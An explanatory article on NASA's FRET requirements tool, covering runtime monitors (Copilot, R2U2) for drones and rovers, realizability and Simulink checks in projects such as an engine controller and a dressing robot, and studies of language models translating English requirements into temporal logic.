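ICAROUS is NASA software that lets unmanned aircraft fly without constant human supervision. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to add monitors for requirements such as staying at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft. An operator would set the distances before a flight, and a violation would trigger an alert. Operators normally install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights, but new requirements would mean generating new C code and reinstalling the software each time. The researchers suggested preparing common monitors in advance, with adjustable numbers.

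For the simulator test, Perez and colleagues connected the airspeed monitor to X-Plane and deliberately stalled an aircraft by raising its nose. The monitor reported a violation after the speed had been too low for 10 seconds and, as in the trace above, kept reporting it after the aircraft recovered.

In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) used the example of a four-rotor aircraft in strong wind. If a motor draws too much current for 10 seconds while the wind is strong, the current must fall back to an acceptable level within another 10 seconds. Otherwise the aircraft might not have enough energy left to reach its destination. The FRETish uses the condition `persisted(10, ...)`, which becomes true once an expression has held for ten time units. The English requirement is about "motor n", but the FRETish has only one variable for current. Because FRETish lacks quantifiers,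 a limitation Farrell and colleagues also encountered, monitoring all four motors would take more variables or copies of the requirement.

Timing is a more serious concern in this prototype, which re-evaluates every monitor whenever any input arrives. The Copilot code described above counts each evaluation as one time step. If the prototype does the same, and readings of current and wind each arrive once a second, the monitors would run twice a second and a 10-second deadline would pass in 5 seconds. Perez and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but they list evaluation on a fixed clock as future work.

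Troupe is an Ames project to build a group of rovers that map unknown terrain together. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues monitored one rover's estimates of its own position, since a wrong estimate could make it hit an obstacle or get stuck. The rover stood still on a table for a minute, then was moved around on it, taken off and put back twice. A Copilot monitor counted invalid changes of location, and its reports coincided with implausible estimates of position and speed. The monitors also sent their results to a ground control system. The researchers had estimated that two safety mechanisms would each catch 99 percent of large position errors, and they want to use monitor data to keep checking such estimates during a mission. One short test with one rover is too little to show whether the 99 percent estimate is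 right.

The drone flights at NASA Langley provide the strongest evidence that Copilot monitors work in flight. A cFS application watched for dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal, and warned of them before they happened. To justify flying it, the team supplied a CopilotVerifier proof and tests of memory use, running time and crashes. Scott and colleagues do not report how many warnings the monitors gave or whether any were false. They describe writing the properties in Copilot and do not mention FRET, so the flights are stronger evidence for the step from Copilot to the aircraft than for the step from FRET to Copilot.

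None of these projects reports regular operational use of monitors generated from FRET. The forum post *More good news from the Ogma team* announced that Space ROS, a version of ROS for spacecraft, had made Ogma a recommended monitoring tool. It also said that Astrobee, a ROS-based robot on the International Space Station, was not using Ogma at the time.

### The second route: R2U2

R2U2, which monitors aircraft, spacecraft and robots with little computing power to spare, can also check FRET requirements. The Troupe rover ran R2U2 and Copilot side by side as separate cFS applications. One requirement R2U2 checked was that the quality of the position signal had to return to "low" within a second of becoming "critical". The rover violated this only during startup.

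Copilot and R2U2 differ mainly in how requirements reach the vehicle. Copilot generates new C code for each set of requirements. R2U2 uses a general monitoring program that, according to its repository, users need to build only once, whatever they want to monitor. A separate compiler called C2PO turns requirements into a file of instructions for that program. This design could avoid much of the reinstallation problem that Dutle and colleagues described for ICAROUS.

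R2U2 also accepts a wider range of formulas. According to its documentation, it evaluates both past-time and future-time formulas for every time point. Its future-time operators have time limits, so the monitor can wait for the data it needs before giving a verdict about an earlier point. Suppose R2U2 checks at each point whether a drop in airspeed is followed by a recovery within ten points. In the trace above, it would give the verdict "false" for time point 2 once the data for point 12 arrived, and it could give a separate verdict for a second drop. The Copilot monitor that FRET and Ogma generate reports only that the requirement has failed at some point in the flight.

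Copilot offers stronger assurance than R2U2 for individual monitors, because CopilotVerifier can produce a proof for each generated program. The route from FRET to Copilot is also better documented. Sljivo and colleagues describe an automatic translation from FRET to R2U2, but they list improving the automation of both routes as future work.

### What a monitor cannot do

A monitor detects violations but does not prevent them. In the airspeed example, the monitor first reports a violation after the 10 seconds have passed, when the aircraft may already have stalled. Engineers can get an earlier warning by monitoring a sign of danger instead of the failure, as the Langley team did with mode changes. Even then, a pilot or another program has to respond. Some other ROS tools can block a message that would break a rule, but Ogma's ROS 2 monitors only report violations.

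Any mistake in a requirement also carries over to its monitor. The airspeed requirement applies whenever altitude is above zero, which includes take-off and landing. Many airliners touch down at well under 100 m/s, so this monitor would report a violation on an ordinary landing approach. If altitude is measured from sea level, the monitor would also report a violation for an aircraft parked at a mountain airport. The 100 m/s threshold is only an illustration, but no proof about the generated code would catch this kind of mistake, because the code implements the requirement correctly.

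The Troupe requirement about signal quality may have a similar problem. It uses three levels, "critical", "low" and "good", and requires a return to "low". If a signal can have only one level at a time, a jump from "critical" straight to "good" would violate the requirement, even though the signal has improved more than required.

Finally, monitors can't detect violations of some requirements. If a rover must "eventually" send its map, with no deadline, no finite run can prove a violation, because the rover might still send the map later. The past-time formula O `map_sent` is false until the rover sends the map, so a monitor that checked it instead would report a violation while the rover still had time to comply. If the requirement has a deadline, a monitor can wait until the deadline passes and then give a definite answer. FRET's default timing is `eventually`, so an engineer can accidentally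 write a requirement with no deadline.

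## What has FRET found in real projects before the system runs?

Engineers can analyze FRET requirements long before the system runs. They can check whether the requirements conflict with each other, which doesn't require a design, and then whether a design satisfies them. In several projects, writing the requirements in FRETish exposed problems before anyone ran either check.

### Can any system meet all the requirements?

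Consider a system with two inputs, a and b, one output, x, and these two requirements, where `!` means "not":

- `whenever a System shall immediately satisfy x`
- `whenever b System shall immediately satisfy !x`

The requirements are consistent, which means that at least one trace satisfies both, such as one where a and b never occur together. But the system doesn't choose its inputs. If a and b can occur together, the requirements are unrealizable, meaning that no system can guarantee both, because x would have to be true and false at once.

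The engineers could give one requirement priority, for instance by changing the second condition to `whenever b & !a`. They could also add an assumption that a and b never occur together, but then someone has to make sure this holds in the real environment.

Requirements can also be unrealizable because they depend on the future. Suppose an output x must be true exactly one time point before an input a is true. For any complete record of a, suitable values of x exist, but a running system has to choose x before it knows the next value of a.

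*Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two autopilot requirements that can conflict. Both apply when the autopilot is in its "maneuver" state and the sensor data is good. If the pilot is in control, the autopilot must switch to "standby" and stay there for the next 5 ticks. If the system is "supported", the autopilot must switch to "transition" within the next 5 ticks. It can't do both if the pilot is in control and the system is supported. But the autopilot controls its own state, so a design that never enters "maneuver" satisfies both requirements. The conflict becomes unavoidable only when something else, such as a third requirement, forces the autopilot into "maneuver", so engineers need to check requirements as a set.

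FRET first splits the requirements into connected components, which are groups of requirements that constrain the same output, directly or through a chain of other requirements. Requirements in different groups cannot conflict, so FRET can check each group separately. It passes each group to Kind 2 or JKind, two model checkers that can handle numbers as well as true and false values.

One of the available algorithms starts with all the states in which the system has not yet violated a requirement. It removes any state where some permitted input leaves the system with no acceptable output, or only with outputs that lead to states already removed. It repeats this until it has no more states to remove. If the system can start in one of the remaining states, the requirements are realizable. In the example with a and b, the first round removes every state, because the system has no acceptable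 output when both inputs are true.

When a group of requirements is unrealizable, FRET reports which ones conflict and lets the user simulate them. Katis and colleagues compared six requirements tools and listed FRET as the only one that split requirements into groups. They also noted that FRET's check did not support liveness requirements, such as an `eventually` with no deadline.

### Conflicts in the dressing-robot requirements

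The dressing-robot study of November 2026 applied the check to a large set of requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues derived the 146 English requirements from an analysis of hazards such as a person blocking the robot's path. In translating them into FRETish, they split some and merged others that turned out to be the same, which gave 117 different requirements.

Merging requirements can lose information. One English requirement was that the robot must listen for speech while it gives audio feedback, and another was that it must stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which only requires the robot to stop the feedback once it detects speech, so a robot that never listened could satisfy it.

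The researchers then ran the realizability check on each category of requirement separately.

| Category | FRETish requirements | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | four unrealizable groups, two timeouts, one crash of Kind 2 |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | two conflicts, plus problems at the first time point |
| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | three problems at the first time point, several timeouts |
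| Control and coordination | 10 | several problems at the first time point |
| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | no problem found |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | no problem found |

Most of the problems arose at the first time point, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to missing assumptions about how the robot starts. Their requirement `Robot shall before dressing_complete satisfy correct_dressing_performed` shows how this can happen, although they do not say whether it was among the failures. If `dressing_complete` is an input and nothing states the assumption that it starts out false, which people would take for granted, the checker has to consider a run in which dressing is already complete at time point 0. In that run, the robot violates the requirement before it can do anything.

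The two conflicts have the same form as the example with a and b. Under one requirement, the robot must immediately satisfy `confirm_command` whenever a command is ambiguous or risky. Under another, the robot must use several modes of communication before `confirm_command` whenever a spoken command is incomplete. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the first requirement requires `confirm_command` to be true now, while the second requires it to be false now. The other conflict is the same, except that loud background noise replaces the incomplete command.

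The requirements about incomplete commands and background noise include a probability of more than 0.9, but FRET's check ignores it and treats them as if the robot had to comply every time. This could cause false alarms, but here the conflict is real because if the robot confirms the command immediately, the chance that it used several modes first is zero.

The researchers proposed a repair in which an ambiguous or risky command also requires the robot to use several modes before it confirms. They ran the check again but did not report the outcome. By FRETish's definitions, the three requirements no longer conflict, because a robot that never confirms any command satisfies all of them. This is also a weakness of the repair, since the original requirement forced the robot to confirm ambiguous commands and the new one only restricts how it may do so.

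The researchers checked each category separately, so they could not find conflicts between categories, such as a safety requirement that contradicts one about communication. The timeouts also left some groups undecided.

### Checking a design in Simulink

A set of requirements can be realizable even if a particular design fails to meet it. In aerospace, the design is often a Simulink model, a diagram of blocks that pass signals to one another. FRET connects to these models through CoCoSim.

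*A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) describes how to check a model against requirements written in FRET. A script extracts the names of the model's blocks and signals. The user imports them into FRET, then matches each component in the requirements to a block and each variable to a signal. FRET translates the past-time formulas into contracts in CoCoSpec, an extension of Lustre. The user adds the contracts to the model, and Kind 2 checks whether the model can violate them. If it can, the design or the requirement may be wrong.

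The translation can change what a requirement means. Luckcuck and colleagues print the contract for an engine requirement that uses the default timing, `eventually`. The requirement's condition is that there are sensor faults while the controller is tracking pilot commands, and its response is that the controller meets its control objectives. The contract is true if the condition has never been true, or if the response has been true at some point since the condition last became true. But Kind 2 requires a contract's guarantees to hold at every step, including the one at which the condition becomes true, so a controller that met its objectives one step later would fail the check. An engineer who left out the timing would therefore get a requirement as strict as `immediately`.

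The largest published test of this route is *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (2020), in which Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues formalized the English requirements for ten systems and analyzed them against the Simulink models that came with them. The systems include a monitor for three redundant sensors, a neural network and an autopilot for a small aircraft. Most of the requirements used few of FRETish's features. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues note in *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) that the most common template in the study had no scope or condition and used the timing `always`. Only the autopilot's requirements used the scope `in`.

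The best-documented result concerns the ambiguous pull-up requirement. In *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, Mavridou presents three interpretations of it and reports that the model satisfied none of them. A single failed check might only mean that the engineer chose the wrong interpretation. Three failures are stronger evidence that the model and the requirement don't match, but they don't show which of the two was wrong.

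To understand such failures, users can trace a counterexample back to both the requirement and the model. Mavridou's slides on tracing show this sentence:

`If autopilot & limits Autopilot shall after 1 step satisfy autopilot & pullup`

She calls it "very different from the initial requirement". It delays the pull-up until two time points after the trigger and requires `autopilot` to be true then. That variable is true when the pilot is not in control and the system is supported and free of failures. The autopilot can't guarantee this because the pilot might take control in the meantime. The sentence is therefore unrealizable on its own, though it may help explain how the model behaves.

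The models were also hard to analyze because they contained trigonometric functions, other nonlinear mathematics and abrupt jumps in value, all of which are difficult for model checkers. One had an algebraic loop, in which a signal depends on its own value at the same time step. Mavridou's slides describe replacing difficult functions with simpler approximations and analyzing parts of a model separately, but some checks still timed out.

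*Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, a related NASA report on the same ten problems, says the researchers extensively tested the translation into contracts. It also describes a connection to Simulink's own verification tool, which lets engineers use FRET's contracts without CoCoSim.

### What engineers learned by writing the requirements

In the engine controller study, people from outside FRET's development team used the tool. Farrell, Luckcuck and their colleagues at Maynooth University in Ireland worked on software that controls a civilian jet engine with an aerospace company, which they name as United Technologies Research Center in 2021 and as Collins Aerospace in their later overview. The company supplied 14 English requirements, 20 test cases and a Simulink model. In monthly meetings over ten months, the group turned these into 42 FRETish requirements, of which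 14 closely followed the English and 28 were more detailed "children".

The first 14 FRETish requirements represented phrases from the English requirements, such as "under sensor faults" and "while tracking pilot commands", as true-or-false variables. This showed the researchers which terms still needed definitions. A "sensor fault", for example, turned out to mean that a reading was missing or too far from its normal value. The researchers had also misunderstood some of the English, and they corrected these mistakes through the meetings. Farrell and colleagues stress that much of the detail came from these discussions and was not in any existing document.

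The company's engineers found the FRETish "much more clear" than the English and said FRET was useful "because it forces you to think about the actual meaning". They also found FRET easy to use, but they already knew other formal tools. They asked for interface fixes, user-defined templates, and a way to export requirements in a machine-readable format.

Some of the published requirements still look wrong. One test case describes a sensor reading that deviates by *at most* R percent from its normal value, but the corresponding FRETish applies when the reading deviates by *more than* R percent. The detailed requirements for a missing sensor reading apply when the observed thrust equals V1, and they require it to equal V2 from that same time point, which is impossible unless V1 and V2 are equal. The researchers meant that the thrust should change from V1 to V2, and they acknowledge that the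 FRETish does not make this obvious. A realizability check might have caught this contradiction, but they do not report running one.

The researchers next set out to check the Simulink model, but had difficulty generating the contracts and attaching them. In their 2025 overview, Farrell and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model, which came directly from the company. They believe NASA has since improved the translation, but the overview gives no verification result for the controller. The benefits they report therefore come from clarifying the requirements.

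The 42 requirements also repeated many definitions. When a definition changed, the researchers had to edit every copy by hand, and missing one could have made the requirements inconsistent. This led them to develop Mu-FRET, an extension of FRET for refactoring requirements, or reorganizing them without changing their meaning. It lets users define a repeated part once and refer to it elsewhere. Chakraborty and colleagues also found repetition in their requirements for the dressing robot. One requirement was contained in another, and five described the same two-stage recovery from failure. The team plans to try Mu-FRET on these requirements.

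The 2025 overview describes two robot projects that also needed other tools. For a rover that inspects hot spots on a map, researchers derived the requirements from a hazard analysis and used theorem proving for some route-planning requirements that Kind 2 could not verify. For a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, researchers wrote 20 requirements when the software was almost complete. Monitors built by hand from these requirements exposed mistakes in the requirements.

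### Can language models write the requirements?

All these projects needed people to translate English into FRETish. A large language model could do that translation, or it could translate the English directly into temporal logic.

Mavridou and colleagues argue for keeping FRETish as an intermediate step between English and logic, because language models sometimes produce false output and engineers can examine FRETish output with FRET's explanations and conflict checks. They also report that in one of their projects, translating English into FRETish first was significantly more accurate than translating it straight into logic, but they give no figures for that project.

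Instead, they cite a finding that intermediate steps raise accuracy by 18 to 43 percent. The finding comes from *InterTrans* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which studied translating program code, not requirements. Its method might translate a Python program into C++ and then into Java, instead of directly into Java. Across three models and three sets of problems, the method raised the share of correct translations by 18.3 to 43.3 percentage points compared with ten attempts at direct translation.

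This is weak evidence for FRETish. The intermediate languages were ordinary programming languages that the models had seen in training. More importantly, the method tries one route after another until a translation passes a set of tests. English requirements rarely come with tests that can identify the right formula, so part of the gain might not carry over.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested how well six language models translate English requirements directly into LTL. They asked each model five times to translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas on the first try ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. With five tries, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 percent of the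 requirements, but someone still had to identify it.

These results show that direct translation is already useful as a first draft. The models date from 2025, so the strongest current ones may do better. Fifteen requirements are too few for a precise success rate, and results vary widely between studies. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) cites one method that reached 94.4 percent on English-to-LTL translation and another that converted 71 percent of a set of Bosch automotive requirements.

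Newcomb and Ochoa did not test FRETish, but their list of errors suggests where it would help. Only two errors involved invalid syntax and six involved a misused operator. FRET's tested templates would prevent many such mistakes. In 18 cases a temporal operator was missing, and FRETish might help because a user can see the timing field. Errors in content were more common. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 29 the model defined a variable badly. A model could make the same mistakes in FRETish, and FRET's translation would preserve them.

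The hardest requirement in the test shows how such an error can survive. It allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. Many of the formulas required the override to be permitted when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did, so a system that always permitted the override would satisfy them. A FRETish version, `whenever !condition1 & !condition2 System shall immediately satisfy override_permitted`, would have the same gap, and a reviewer could easily approve it because it reads so much like the English.

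Neither route can supply information missing from the English. The 30 seconds that replaced "timely" for the dressing robot came from the expert's experience with laboratory experiments. A language model could suggest a number, but someone who knows the robot would still have to decide whether that number is safe.
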